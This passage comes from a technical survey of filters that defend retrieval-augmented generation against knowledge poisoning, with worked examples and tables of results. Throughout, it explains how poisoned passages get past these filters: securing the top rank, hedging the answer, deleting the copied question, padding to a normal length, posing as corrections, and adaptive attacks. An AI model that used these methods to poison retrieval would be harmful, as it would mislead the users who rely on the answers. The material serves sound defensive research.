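| Contradicts | 2, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 2, 5 |

The graph has eight of the 15 possible edges. Passages 2 and 5 agree with each other, so {2, 5} is a consistent set, but the filter keeps {1, 3, 4, 6} because it is larger. If passages 2 and 5 are the poisoned ones, the result is the same as oracle removal.

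Swapping the years in the table leaves every edge in place. Passages 1, 3, 4 and 6 are now poisoned and give 1947, while 2 and 5 are genuine and give 1932. The filter again keeps {1, 3, 4, 6}, so the reader receives the false date four times and never sees the true date, which it would have received twice without the filter. Both error rates are 100%.

When each side has three passages, the two sets tie and the side with the passage in the top position wins. An attacker who controls half the passages therefore needs only the top position to win.

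### The guarantee and its conditions

Shen and colleagues prove two results about which passages survive. The simpler one assumes that the NLI model makes no mistakes, that all benign answers agree, that every poisoned answer contradicts every benign one, and that fewer than half of the k passages are poisoned. The benign passages then form a consistent set of more than k/2. Any consistent set that contains a poisoned passage must exclude all the benign ones, so it has fewer than k/2 members. The largest consistent set therefore contains all the benign passages and no poisoned ones.

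The other result allows for errors. Let m be the number of benign passages, ε₁ the rate at which the NLI model finds a contradiction between two benign answers, and ε₂ the rate at which it misses one between a benign and a poisoned answer. The theorem requires that at most a fifth of the passages are poisoned and that

ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

for some small constants μ between 0 and 1/2 and δ between 0 and 1, where e is about 2.718. If k is also large enough, the probability that any poisoned passage survives shrinks exponentially as k grows.

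For ten passages with two poisoned, m is 8. If μ is 1/4 and δ is close to zero, the theorem allows the NLI model to miss up to about 23% of real contradictions, but limits its rate of false contradictions to about 3%. For a hundred passages with twenty poisoned, that limit drops to 0.3%. The theorem's guarantee is strongest when k is large, but a given NLI model has a roughly fixed error rate, so it will exceed the limit once k is large enough.

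A simulation gives a better idea of what happens with few passages. It used error rates too high for the theorem, with 5% for invented contradictions and 20% or 40% for missed ones. Poison almost never entered a largest set until more than about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were poisoned.

Both the proof and the simulation assume that the NLI model's errors are independent, but an attacker can make them depend on one another. In the six-passage example, if passage 2 leads the reader to answer "1932 or 1947", the NLI model may find no conflict with any of the four genuine passages, and the largest set becomes {1, 2, 3, 4, 6}. Shen and colleagues tested this attack on a version of the filter for longer lists. When the attacker's passage was in first place, it entered the final set for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for the ordinary attack. But accuracy did not fall, because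 a reader given "1932 or 1947" alongside several plain statements of 1932 usually answers 1932.

### Who is in the majority

In the main experiments, Google Search supplied ten passages per question and the attacker controlled one. GPT-4o marked the answers. These are the shares it marked correct when the attacker's passage contained false statements:

| Reader and dataset | Filter | No attack | Poison ranked 1st | Poison ranked 10th |
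|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | None | 64% | 43% | 17% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | None | 56% | 56% | 42% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 60% | 57% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini, RealtimeQA | None | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | None | 67% | 59% | 64% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 66% | 64% | 66% |

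Only 100 of the questions came from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, so differences of a few points there mean little. The filter restores most of the points lost to an attack and lowers scores only slightly when there is no attack.

Checking every subset of fifty passages would take too long, so the system draws twenty random samples of two passages each, favouring higher-ranked passages. It answers from each sample and builds the graph from those twenty answers. In each draw, the top passage has about a 10% chance of being picked and the last about 0.06%. Under an attack that planted instructions to the model, the attack success rate on RealtimeQA was therefore about 22% when the malicious passage ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. RobustRAG did better when the malicious passage ranked first.

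The filter drops passages that give no answer before it builds the graph, so the majority that matters is among the passages that remain. One planted passage in ten is below the theorem's limit of a fifth, but its share grows as other passages are dropped. On average, only 26% of the retrieved passages on RealtimeQA contained the true answer word for word, compared with 31% on Natural Questions and 19% on TriviaQA. Exact matching will miss some correct answers, but three planted passages in ten could still often equal or outnumber the honest passages that give an answer.

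To test several planted passages at once, Shen and colleagues replaced the passages that lacked the answer with rephrased copies of those that had it. This isolates the effect of the attack, but it also gives the filter the majority of correct passages it needs. With the last four of ten passages under attack, accuracy on the altered RealtimeQA was about 52%, twice that of RobustRAG. The same attack on the original search results would probably reduce accuracy more.

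### Lone poison, copied news and true corrections

A single planted passage has no other poison to cluster with. When Zhou and colleagues planted one, TrustRAG's first stage had an F1 score between 2% and 10%, compared with at least 67% when they planted two or more. F1 combines how much of the poison a filter catches with how much of what it removes is poison. They present this as deliberate, since the first stage is meant to spare clean passages and leave lone poison to the second. RAGDefender has no such backup for lone poison. If it correctly estimates that one passage is poisoned, it looks at the most similar pair of passages, which get identical scores. It can therefore remove the planted passage only if that passage is in the pair and the tie-break happens to select it.

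Checking for contradictions suits this case better, provided that at least two honest passages answer the question, or that one does and ranks above the poisoned passage. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tested five single-passage attacks against five defences, including TrustRAG, and found that some attacks succeeded against every defence in at least some settings.

Copied news causes opposite errors in the two kinds of filter. Suppose four newspapers print the same agency report on the bridge, with small edits that defeat an exact-duplicate check. Their embeddings are close and their wording overlaps heavily. TrustRAG uses both signs to recognise poison, and RAGDefender would also rank these passages as the most suspicious. ReliabilityRAG would keep all four because they agree, but would count them as four independent sources. If the agency got the year wrong, the four copies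 would outvote two independent sources that had it right.

True corrections are even harder for these filters to handle. Suppose a company replaced its chief executive last week. Of ten retrieved pages, seven name the old one, one announces the new one and two name nobody. ReliabilityRAG keeps the seven and drops the announcement, even if the announcement ranks first, because it uses rank only to break ties between sets of equal size. The second stage of TrustRAG would probably drop the announcement too, since the model's memory predates the change and matches the outdated pages. Losing the announcement would defeat one of the main purposes of RAG, which is to supply newer information than the model has. Shen and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with questions that have several valid answers, and suggest that a system could present each consistent set or ask the user which was meant.

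Attackers already imitate corrections. CorruptRAG, a single-passage attack, presents the false answer as an update missing from older sources. DenialRAG names the correct answer, calls it outdated or mistaken, and offers the false one in its place. Such a passage can have the same form as an honest announcement of a new chief executive, with one text contradicting all the others and explaining why they are wrong. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the ten passages, such as who published the page and whether the company's own site confirms it.

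## Filters that use a language model's answers, knowledge or attention

The filters in this section use one of four signals: a language model's direct verdict on a passage, the answer the model gives based on the passage, the change in its answer when the passage is removed, or the model's attention to the passage while answering. A verdict can draw on facts the model learned in training, including facts missing from the retrieved passages. The other three signals reflect a passage's effect on the answer, and a true passage can have as much effect as a false one.

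### A direct verdict on the passage

The simplest method is to ask a language model whether a passage looks poisoned. This takes one call per passage, or one per query if the prompt contains all the candidate passages. A model given only the passage has to judge it by its style, its plausibility and whatever the model learned about the subject in training.

How useful such clues are depends on the attack. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) asked ten people with language-processing research experience to rate 600 documents. They flagged 83.3% of the documents from an early attack that produces garbled text, 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's, 14.7% of those from Qian's own more fluent attack, and 7.3% of benign documents. Among automatic detectors, a perplexity check with a fixed cut-off caught 94.2% of the documents from one attack but 8.7% of Qian's, and detectors trained on data caught about a third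 of Qian's. None of these tests used a prompted model, but a model that sees only the passage would have much the same clues. A detection rate for such a filter is therefore hard to interpret unless the attack is named.

*SeCon-RAG*, whose clustering step was described in the previous section, gives the model more information to judge by. In its second stage, a model extracts each passage's intent, the people and things it names, and the relations between them. The model then judges whether the passage fits the query and agrees with both the other retrieved passages and the model's own knowledge. It labels each passage poisoned, conflicting, irrelevant or trustworthy, and answers only from the trustworthy ones.

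The first stage combines the same extraction with clustering. A model compares each document's entities and relations with those of ten clean documents hand-picked by the researchers, and scores the similarity from 0 to 1. The filter removes a document only if both the clustering test and this comparison flag it. The comparison assumes that true documents contain densely connected facts, while poisoned ones tend to contain an isolated claim. But a genuine one-line notice that a bridge has closed would also look isolated. The published formula also contradicts the description, since it flags documents far from a cluster's centre, while the stated aim is to remove those too close to it.

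The tests used three question-answering datasets and five readers. These are the attack success rates (ASR) on HotpotQA with the full filter:

| Reader | Prompt injection | 20% poisoning | 100% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 0.8% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.5% | 21.8% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 18.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 5.5% | 8.0% |

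With the two smallest readers, light poisoning succeeded more often than heavy poisoning. Clustering is less useful when there are few planted passages, so the result depends more on the model's judgment, which may be poor in a small model.

Removing the verdict stage raised the ASR more than removing the first stage did. With Mistral-12B on HotpotQA at 100% poisoning, the ASR was 8% for the full system, 25% without the first stage and 56% without the verdict stage. Accuracy without the verdict stage was 68%. This and the 56% ASR add up to 124%, so some outputs must have counted as both correct and attacked, even though the paper defines accuracy as an exact match with the true answer.

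*SeCon-RAG* gives running times but not the number of model calls. On Natural Questions under heavy poisoning, a batch took 1.06 minutes, compared with 0.67 for TrustRAG. Applying the first stage to the whole corpus, as the method describes, would require an extraction and a comparison for each document, or more than five million calls for the 2.7 million texts of Natural Questions. The operator could make these calls before any user asks a question.

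### The answer a passage induces

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a small model to preview what each passage would do to the reader. Their filter, FilterRAG, gives the small model the query q and one candidate passage d, and records its answer a. It then looks in the passage for words similar in meaning to those in the query or the answer, and calculates

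frequency density = (number of times those words occur in d) / (number of different words in d).

FilterRAG drops the passage if the result is 0.2 or more. The reasoning is that an attacker has to fit both the question's subject and the false answer into a short text, while a genuine passage usually covers other things too.

Suppose a planted passage about the bridge has 22 different words, and "bridge", "opened", "year" and "1947" occur eight times in total. Its density is 8/22, or 0.36, so the filter drops it. An encyclopedia passage with 95 different words and nine such occurrences has a density of 0.09 and stays. But the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" has a density of at least 0.6, because three of its five words match. The small model's answer makes the density depend on the claim in the passage, but the formula doesn't test whether the claim is right.

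The filter needs one small-model call per candidate, plus the reader's usual call. Edemacu and colleagues tested it on 100 questions per dataset, always with two poisoned and two clean candidates, of which the reader received at most two. They also tested ML-FilterRAG, which replaces the fixed threshold with a classifier that uses frequency density, perplexity and two other features. With GPT-3.5 as the reader and black-box PoisonedRAG as the attack, they reported (correct answers first, then ASR):

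| Dataset | Clean corpus | Poisoned, no filter | FilterRAG | ML-FilterRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 91.3% / 8.0% | 4.2% / 94.0% | 88.1% / 8.2% | 90.3% / 9.0% |
| MS-MARCO | 85.9% / 6.0% | 16.0% / 82.0% | 82.0% / 9.0% | 85.1% / 6.0% |
| Natural Questions | 83.1% / 1.0% | 10.8% / 88.0% | 75.6% / 3.0% | 81.1% / 2.0% |

The clean-corpus column shows "attack success" without any attack because the reader sometimes gave the attacker's answer on its own. With LLaMA-3 as the reader, this happened on 31% of HotpotQA questions. FilterRAG's 8.2% on HotpotQA is therefore about as low as the measure could go. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was 7.5 points below the clean-corpus figure, so the paper's closing claim that the gap is at most 0.2% holds only for its best results.

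The fixed mix of candidates makes the task easier than it would be in practice. A perfect filter would always leave two clean passages, whereas PoisonedRAG often fills almost the whole top five. Edemacu and colleagues also did not test other attacks. They trained the classifier on labelled poison that GPT-4o wrote in imitation of PoisonedRAG, so their results give little idea of how it would handle poison written in a different style.

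On MS-MARCO, with GPT-4 as the reader, a threshold of 0.1 kept the attack success rate (ASR) to 5%, but accuracy was only 62.4% because the filter also discarded clean passages that the reader needed. Raising the threshold to 0.2 increased the ASR to 9% and accuracy to 84.0%. At 0.3, more poisoned passages got through, so the ASR rose to 20% and accuracy fell to 76.4%.

The filter's performance also depends on how it matches words and which small model it uses. When it counted only exact word matches, poison made up 41.5% of the passages that reached the reader, compared with 6.5% at the default setting, so an attacker could benefit from using synonyms. Replacing LLaMA-3 with the older LLaMA-2 as the small model raised the poisoned share to 21.5%.

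### The change when a passage is left out

A leave-one-out filter runs the reading model with all the passages, then again with each passage removed in turn. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in its Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch (ZKIP). A different system by Cheng and colleagues, also called RAGuard, relies on perplexity.

ZKIP converts the answers into embeddings and computes s_i, the cosine similarity between the answer from all the passages and the answer without passage i. It also estimates the entropy H of each answer from the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. Higher entropy means more uncertainty. The suspicion score is

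A_i = (1 − s_i) + 0.5 × max(0, H_all − H_without i).

The score rises if leaving out the passage changes the answer, and rises further if it makes the model more certain.

Suppose the model gets three passages: P1 gives 1947, C1 gives 1932 and C3 gives no year. The model answers 1947 with an entropy of 0.9. Without P1, it answers 1932 with an entropy of 0.3, and the two answers have a similarity of 0.7, so P1 scores (1 − 0.7) + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.6. Without C1, the answer is still 1947, but the entropy drops to 0.4 because no passage contradicts 1947, so C1 scores 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.25. Removing C3 changes nothing, so C3 scores zero, and the filter removes P1.

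The method calls the reading model k + 1 times for k passages, which is six calls for five passages and eleven for ten. If the filter removes one passage, the system needs no further call, since the model has already answered without that passage. In the main experiments, ZKIP removed only the highest-scoring passage. Elsewhere, the paper describes a threshold below which the filter removes nothing. Without one, the filter would remove a passage for every query, attacked or not.

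Kumar and colleagues tested ZKIP on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini as the reader and at most one poisoned passage among the five retrieved. Their dataset had 1,000 samples, each with a question and a genuine passage. For 300 of them, a language model had rewritten the passage to include invented facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning. With 10% of the samples poisoned, the attack success rate was 10.1% without a defence, 7.2% when they trained the retriever to rank poison lower, and zero with ZKIP. With 30% poisoned, the rate with ZKIP was still zero.

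These zeros are weaker evidence than they look because the attack seldom worked even without a defense, with an ASR between 2.9% and 10.1% across the undefended tests of the ordinary retriever. Kumar and colleagues ran each condition once, with between 33 and 190 queries open to attack. Zero successes in 33 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%, and zero in 190 attempts with a rate of up to about 1.6%. They have not yet tested ZKIP against PoisonedRAG, but they list that test as a priority.

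Their most serious known weakness is that they can miss several planted passages that agree. If two planted passages both give 1947, the reader still answers 1947 when either one is removed, so neither looks influential. Kumar and colleagues propose repeating the process after each removal, but report no results for this version. If the two planted passages score close to zero at the start, the first passage removed may well be a different one. Kumar and colleagues also warn that ZKIP can miss a false date only a year away from the true one, because the two answers have similar embeddings.

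### Attention

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, look for influence inside the model because leaving passages out takes a lot of computation. Language models use attention weights to determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. Choudhary and colleagues reason that a single poisoned passage that overrides nine genuine ones will usually receive a disproportionate share of attention, especially on the words that state the false answer. They treat attention as a rough indicator of influence and do not claim that it measures cause.

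Their Attention-Variance Filter averages the attention weights across all the model's layers. If A[i, j] is the average attention from answer token i to input token j, a passage's raw score is the sum of A[i, j] over every answer token and the passage's α most-attended tokens. Dividing this score by the total for all passages gives the passage's percentage share. They tried α = 5, α = 10 and all tokens.

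The filter first sorts the passages by attention, which reduces the effect of their original positions, and then measures attention again. If the variance of the passages' attention shares exceeds a threshold, it removes the passage with the largest share and repeats the measurement. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed the maximum fraction of passages the operator allows. In the main tests, this limit was one of the ten passages.

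The default variance threshold is 26.2. Choudhary and colleagues set it at the mean plus one standard deviation of the variances for clean passages, accepting some false alarms to miss less poison. With ten passages, an even split gives each a share of 10%. If one has 28% and the other nine have 8% each, the variance is (18² + 9 × 2²)/10 = 36, which is above the threshold, so the filter removes the passage with 28%. When the other nine share the rest equally, the threshold corresponds to a largest share of about 25%.

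Choudhary and colleagues describe the method as needing no extra passes through the model. However, the published algorithm measures attention once for sorting and again in each round, and the system must generate a new answer after a removal. In the main tests, that comes to about three runs of the model when the filter removes a passage, far fewer than the eleven ZKIP would need. The filter also requires access to the model's internals. GPT-4o doesn't expose these, so the researchers measured attention in Mistral-7B instead.

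They used 100 questions per dataset and averaged the attack results over five runs. These are the results when one of ten passages was a PoisonedRAG text and the filter counted attention to all tokens (each cell shows the figure without the filter, then with it):

| Reader and dataset | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 72% → 64% | 50% → 57% | 23% → 9% |
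| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 62% → 58% | 52% → 53% | 9% → 4% |
| Llama 2, RealtimeQA | 61% → 56% | 57% → 57% | 17% → 7% |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 59% → 54% | 57% → 52% | 6% → 4% |
| GPT-4o, RealtimeQA | 70% → 63% | 56% → 61% | 27% → 9% |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 61% → 56% | 56% → 59% | 5% → 2% |

The ASR falls in every row, but accuracy under attack doesn't always rise. With Llama 2 on Natural Questions, the filter prevented a few attacks but lost more correct answers than it saved. The filter helped much more against planted instructions. With Llama 2 on RealtimeQA, it reduced that attack's ASR from 88% to 5% and raised accuracy from 6% to 60%.

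Choudhary and colleagues also tested how well attention variance distinguishes a poisoned set of passages from its clean counterpart. It identified the poisoned set 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used only successful attacks and supplied both versions of the set, whereas a deployed filter receives only one.

An attacker who knows the filter can try to spread the attention more evenly. In tests on 20 questions per dataset, such attacks reached an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 35%. They needed full access to the model and the other passages, and took up to 10,000 seconds per question.

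### GuardRAG as a comparison

ZKIP and the attention filter work best against a lone poisoned passage. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks in which several planted passages support one another. It uses no signal from a language model and makes no extra calls to one. Like the filters in the previous section, it clusters embeddings, but it defines a group differently.

GuardRAG retrieves twice as many passages as the reader needs and removes near-duplicates (cosine similarity of at least 0.98). It then finds the distance from each remaining passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and places a threshold in the middle of the largest gap. Suppose five planted passages have nearest-neighbour distances of 0.30 to 0.35 and five clean ones have 0.72 to 0.85. The largest gap runs from 0.35 to 0.72, so the threshold is 0.535. If the threshold is above about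 0.70, GuardRAG sets it to zero, which in effect stops the filter from grouping any passages.

GuardRAG merges passages into groups using this threshold and considers only groups of three or more. Each gets the score

suspicion = (similarity to the query) × log(group size + 1) × (1 / average distance from the group's centre).

The filter deletes the whole group with the highest score, however low that score is. If the only group of three or more passages is clean, the filter deletes it.

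In the main tests, Jiao and colleagues planted five passages per question and used six readers. With the filter, the average attack success rate (ASR) of black-box PoisonedRAG was 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS-MARCO. The filter removed at least 95% of the poison and at most 10% of the clean passages. When an attacker used feedback from the filter to choose less similar passages, the filter removed 72% of the poison and the ASR was 23%, compared with 77% without a defence.

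Treating agreement as suspicious can remove clean passages and lower accuracy. In tests without poison, GuardRAG removed 11.4% of ordinary clean passages. When the clean passages included paraphrases of one another, it removed 35.6%, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Under attack, it can remove a smaller share of clean passages because it deletes only one group, which is then usually the poison.

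A pair of planted passages can also get past both GuardRAG and ZKIP. The pair is too small a group for GuardRAG to delete by itself, and each passage can hide the other's influence from ZKIP.

### Influence versus malice

Suppose nobody has attacked the question about the bridge, and only one of ten clean passages gives the opening year. The reader answers 1932 because of that passage, and without it would probably answer "I don't know". ZKIP will therefore tend to give this passage its highest score, and much of the reader's attention may go to it as well. If the passage is short and direct, FilterRAG will also rate it as suspicious. A filter that removes the most influential passage may therefore remove the only evidence, because the answer depends on this passage just as a successful attack depends on poison.

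Kumar and colleagues reply that ZKIP measures more than importance. They argue that true and poisoned passages can both be important, but leaving out a poisoned one makes the model's answer more stable and less uncertain. Their formula only partly supports this. The first term, 1 − s_i, measures how far the answer moves but not in which direction, so a change from 1932 to 1947 counts the same as the reverse. Only the entropy term depends on direction, and it can add to a passage's score but never subtracts from it when leaving out a true passage makes the model less certain.

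The filter could cause an attack to succeed. Suppose the reader receives one passage that gives 1932 and another that gives 1947, and correctly answers 1932. The answer changes to 1947 only when the true passage is left out. If leaving out either passage changes the entropy by a similar amount, the true passage gets the higher score, so the filter removes it and the reader answers 1947.

Kumar and colleagues have not yet reported an experiment that uses each term separately, which could show how much the entropy term helps. They trained classifiers to recognise poison from a set of influence measurements. A neural classifier scored 0.732 on a measure that combines precision with the share of poison found, compared with 0.377 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum. The measurements therefore seem to contain useful information that a simple sum may miss, and ZKIP's score is close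 to a simple sum. However, training the neural classifier requires labelled poison, which ZKIP is designed not to need. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that ZKIP may remove a benign passage that contains a unique fact.

Choudhary and colleagues handle the problem by explicitly assuming that at least two benign passages support the correct answer, so if the filter removes one, the other remains. They concede that the filter may discard true passages when very few contain the answer, and that no filter of this kind can settle a one-to-one conflict between passages without outside information. The assumption will often fail in practice. Only about a quarter of Shen and colleagues' search results for RealtimeQA contained the true answer word for word, so some questions probably had one such passage or none.

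The accuracy figures without an attack support the same conclusion. In the table above, the attention filter could remove no more than one passage in ten, yet accuracy fell by four to eight points. Removing a random passage would probably do less damage. Some of the loss may come from the change in passage order, but such a loss would also be expected if the filter often removed the passage with the answer.

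Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that FilterRAG's single threshold can discard legitimate text that shares many words with the query. To address this, they use the classifier with more features, which recovered most of the lost accuracy on Natural Questions. But those features still describe the passage's wording and the small model's response to it, and none indicates whether the passage is the only one with the answer.

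A filter that uses the model's own knowledge may also remove recent news. TrustRAG, for example, would probably remove the announcement of a new chief executive. If one retrieved notice reports that a bridge closed last week and nine older pages describe it as open, the notice would fail two of the three checks in *SeCon-RAG*'s verdict stage.

*SeCon-RAG* presents its finer analysis as a way to avoid discarding useful text. It reports higher accuracy on clean data, for example 82% on Natural Questions with Mistral-12B, compared with 68% for the undefended system. But its three datasets date from 2016 to 2019, so the models could have learned many of the answers in training, and a model can answer such questions correctly from memory despite a bad passage. The results cannot show how often the filter would reject accurate news.

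A model's memory is most useful for well-known facts that don't change. Qian found that models sometimes ignored poisoned passages about facts such as the speed of light, and attributed about 18% of the attack's failures to this kind of prior knowledge. Memory is a poor reason to remove a retrieved notice about whether a bridge is open today, because answering that question depends much more on retrieval.

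## Detection results and the threshold that decides removal

A filter scores each retrieved passage and then compares the score with a threshold. It can rank the passages well and still make bad decisions if the threshold doesn't suit the scores. Halving every suspicion score in the bridge example from the first section lowers P1 from 0.95 to 0.475 and P5 from 0.35 to 0.175, but the order of the ten passages stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.88. A filter with its threshold at 0.50 now removes nothing, and its miss rate rises from 20% to 100%. Moving the threshold to 0.25 restores the old decisions.

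If the attacker rewrites the five poisoned passages until they score no higher than clean ones, the AUROC drops to about 0.5 and no threshold can separate the two kinds of passage. An operator who sees only that the filter is missing poison can't tell whether this has happened or the threshold is misplaced, and only a misplaced threshold is easy to fix.

Kumar and Sahaym ran ten filters on the same candidates to tell the two failures apart. Seven were their own re-implementations of published defences, and the other three used a single scorer of their own with different threshold rules. The scorer is a small neural network, trained on labelled poison, that estimates the probability that a passage is poisoned.

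The study, a small preprint, uses one retriever and four corpora (Natural Questions, medical, financial and legal) of 21,000 to 34,000 documents each. Each corpus has 100 target questions, of which 40 are used to train the scorer, 20 to set the thresholds and 40 for evaluation. With ten candidates per question, each result is based on about 400 passages. A conference rejected an earlier version, and Kumar and Sahaym withdrew all of that version's numerical results after auditing their code.

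### Two shortcuts in the test data

Kumar and Sahaym suspected that filters do well in tests because the poison is easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to its false content. They measure two such reasons, neither of which requires running a filter:

containment = share of poisoned passages that contain the target question word for word

length overlap = share of poisoned passages whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of clean passages

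Containment ignores capitals and punctuation. If an attack targets the question "When did the bridge open?", any passage that begins with that question has 100% containment. If nine in ten clean passages have between 80 and 200 words, a 40-word poisoned passage falls outside that range and lowers the length overlap.

In the unaltered test data, containment was 100% on all four corpora. Length overlap was 100% on Natural Questions, 91% on the financial corpus and zero on the other two. The length overlap on the legal corpus is weak evidence about the attack, because Kumar and Sahaym had cut every legal document into pieces of exactly 150 words.

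They then built two crude detectors, one that only looks for the question in the passage and one that only counts words. On the medical corpus, the word counter found every poisoned passage and removed no clean ones. The question detector also found every poisoned passage but removed 0.5% of the clean ones. A perfect result on this test set is therefore not evidence that a filter can recognise anything beyond length or a copied question.

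*CamoDocs* supports the point about copied questions, since filtering out passages that repeat the user's question stopped most existing attacks in its tests, including PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG. The researchers had a reason to stress this weakness in existing attacks, because the paper presents a new attack designed to avoid it, but the check is simple enough for others to repeat.

The two measures are only a rough guide. Kumar and Sahaym use them to predict which corpora will give near-perfect results, but they have only four corpora to test this on. The predicted direction was wrong for 40 of 90 individual combinations of corpus, attack and filter.

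### Removing the question

PoisonedRAG's published files contain only the false text, and its code adds the target question when it plants a passage. An experimenter who runs the code therefore tests a different attack from one who reads the files. Kumar and Sahaym compared the two on Natural Questions, where the poison was the original researchers' own, and changed nothing else. Each cell gives the result with the question, then without it:

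| Filter | AUROC | Miss rate | Clean-removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.773 → 0.729 | 100% → 100% | 0.5% → 0.5% |
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 0.953 → 0.758 | 19.1% → 76.3% | 6.5% → 6.1% |
| DRS | 0.539 → 0.450 | 85.4% → 93.0% | 15.4% → 16.4% |
| TrustRAG, stage one | no score | 0% → 7.0% | 14.9% → 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | no score | 4.5% → 17.2% | 2.5% → 11.7% |
| Contradiction filter | no score | 93.5% → 86.6% | 45.8% → 38.8% |
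| Question detector | 1.000 → 0.718 | 0% → 88.2% | 2.5% → 2.3% |

RAGuard had caught four in five poisoned passages but now caught fewer than one in four, probably because its similarity test depended on the copied question. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages, compared with 99% before, so the attacker lost little. The loss would probably be greater in a corpus of millions of documents.

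A better threshold would not have fixed RAGuard's misses on poison shortened by deleting the question. When Kumar and Sahaym set the threshold to remove 5% of clean passages, RAGuard missed 79.6% of the shortened poison, so most of the useful signal was gone. Cheng and colleagues had reported misses of at most 6.7% when GPT-4 paraphrased the poison, but paraphrasing, unlike deletion, can leave text that resembles the original question. Some of the gap may also come from the re-implementation, which missed more poison than the original RAGuard even before the poison was shortened.

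The perplexity filter failed differently. Its AUROC was 0.773, which means it ranked a poisoned passage above a clean one about 77% of the time, but it removed no poisoned passages because its threshold was higher than all of their scores.

The contradiction filter, a version of the one in ReliabilityRAG, did worse than removing passages at random, probably because the five planted passages often outnumbered the unpoisoned ones that answer the question.

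TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up better because they detect passages that resemble one another, and five texts written to support the same false answer are still similar without the question. Kumar and Sahaym also ran the original code of both filters. Given five clean and five poisoned passages, TrustRAG's first stage removed 99.6% of the poison with the question and 98.0% without it. On the retriever's top five passages, leaving out the question lowered that stage's removal rate from 99.0% to 85.0% and RAGDefender's from 71.4% to 59.6%. With the question included, TrustRAG also left most queries with no passages.

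These tests raise a doubt about TrustRAG's published results. Zhou and colleagues describe leaving the question off, but Kumar and Sahaym found no option for this in the released attack code. The counts fit the written description better. Zhou and colleagues report a poisoned share of 48% on Natural Questions, which matches the 2.40 poisoned passages that Kumar and Sahaym counted in the top five without the question. With the question, they counted 4.79.

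### Changing the length

Kumar and Sahaym next padded the short poisoned medical passages until they were as long as clean ones. They used three kinds of padding: sentences from clean documents, the same sentences with their words shuffled, and invented words. If a filter fails with all three, the meaning of the padding can't be the cause.

| | Unpadded | Clean sentences | Shuffled words | Invented words |
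|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, miss rate | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0% | 0% |
| RAGuard, miss rate | 0% | 51.9% | 0% | 0% |
| TrustRAG stage one, miss rate | 0% | 78.1% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's scorer, miss rate | 0% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's scorer, AUROC | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.953 | 0.999 |

With shuffled padding, their scorer had an AUROC of 0.953, the same as RAGuard's on Natural Questions in the earlier test, but it missed 98.6% of the poison at its normal threshold of 0.5. With a threshold that removed 5% of clean passages, it would have missed 32.1%. With invented words, the scorer ranked the passages almost perfectly but missed 97.4% of the poison at 0.5, although the 5% threshold would have caught all of it.

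The scorer had learned that short passages are poisoned, so it gave longer ones a low probability of being poisoned. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained it without length information, the miss rate with shuffled padding fell from 98.8% to 2.6%. A decision-tree model trained on the original features missed no poisoned passages. The large gap between ranking and decision therefore comes from one badly calibrated scorer, which shows that such a gap can occur but not that it is common among published filters. TrustRAG's first stage also failed with all three kinds of padding, but it gives no score, so its AUROC cannot be calculated.

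The results with shuffled padding also led Kumar and Sahaym to withdraw the lead finding of an earlier draft, that the perplexity filter failed once poisoned passages were as long as clean ones. Fluent padding lowers a passage's perplexity whatever its length. Shuffled words raise it, and with that padding the filter caught every poisoned passage, as did RAGuard. Neither result shows how length affects detection, because the padding itself changes these filters' scores.

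### What recalibration can repair

If a scorer still tends to rank poisoned passages as more suspicious than clean ones, an operator can recover some of the lost detection by resetting the threshold. Kumar and Sahaym set a new threshold using the scores of held-out clean passages. On poisoned medical passages padded with clean sentences, this lowered their scorer's miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% and raised the clean-removal rate by about 1.5 percentage points. A stricter threshold would catch more poison but also remove more clean passages.

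Removing the question as well as matching the length lowered the scorer's AUROC on the medical corpus to 0.503, about the same as guessing. The new threshold then improved the miss rate by only three points. These changes also made the poisoned passages harder to retrieve. The retriever returned only 18% of the altered passages on the medical corpus, but it still returned 69% on the financial corpus and 50% on the legal corpus.

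Removing the question raised the scorer's miss rate by 42 points on the financial corpus but by less than one point on the medical corpus. Matching the length raised it by about one point on the financial corpus and by 98 points on the medical corpus. A researcher who tested only one change on one corpus could miss the shortcut the filter was relying on and conclude that the filter was sound.

All these changes are fixed edits that an attacker could make without knowing the filter. Attackers who know the filter and can test passages against it evade it more often, so miss rates measured on fixed edits likely underestimate how many poisoned passages a determined attacker would get through.

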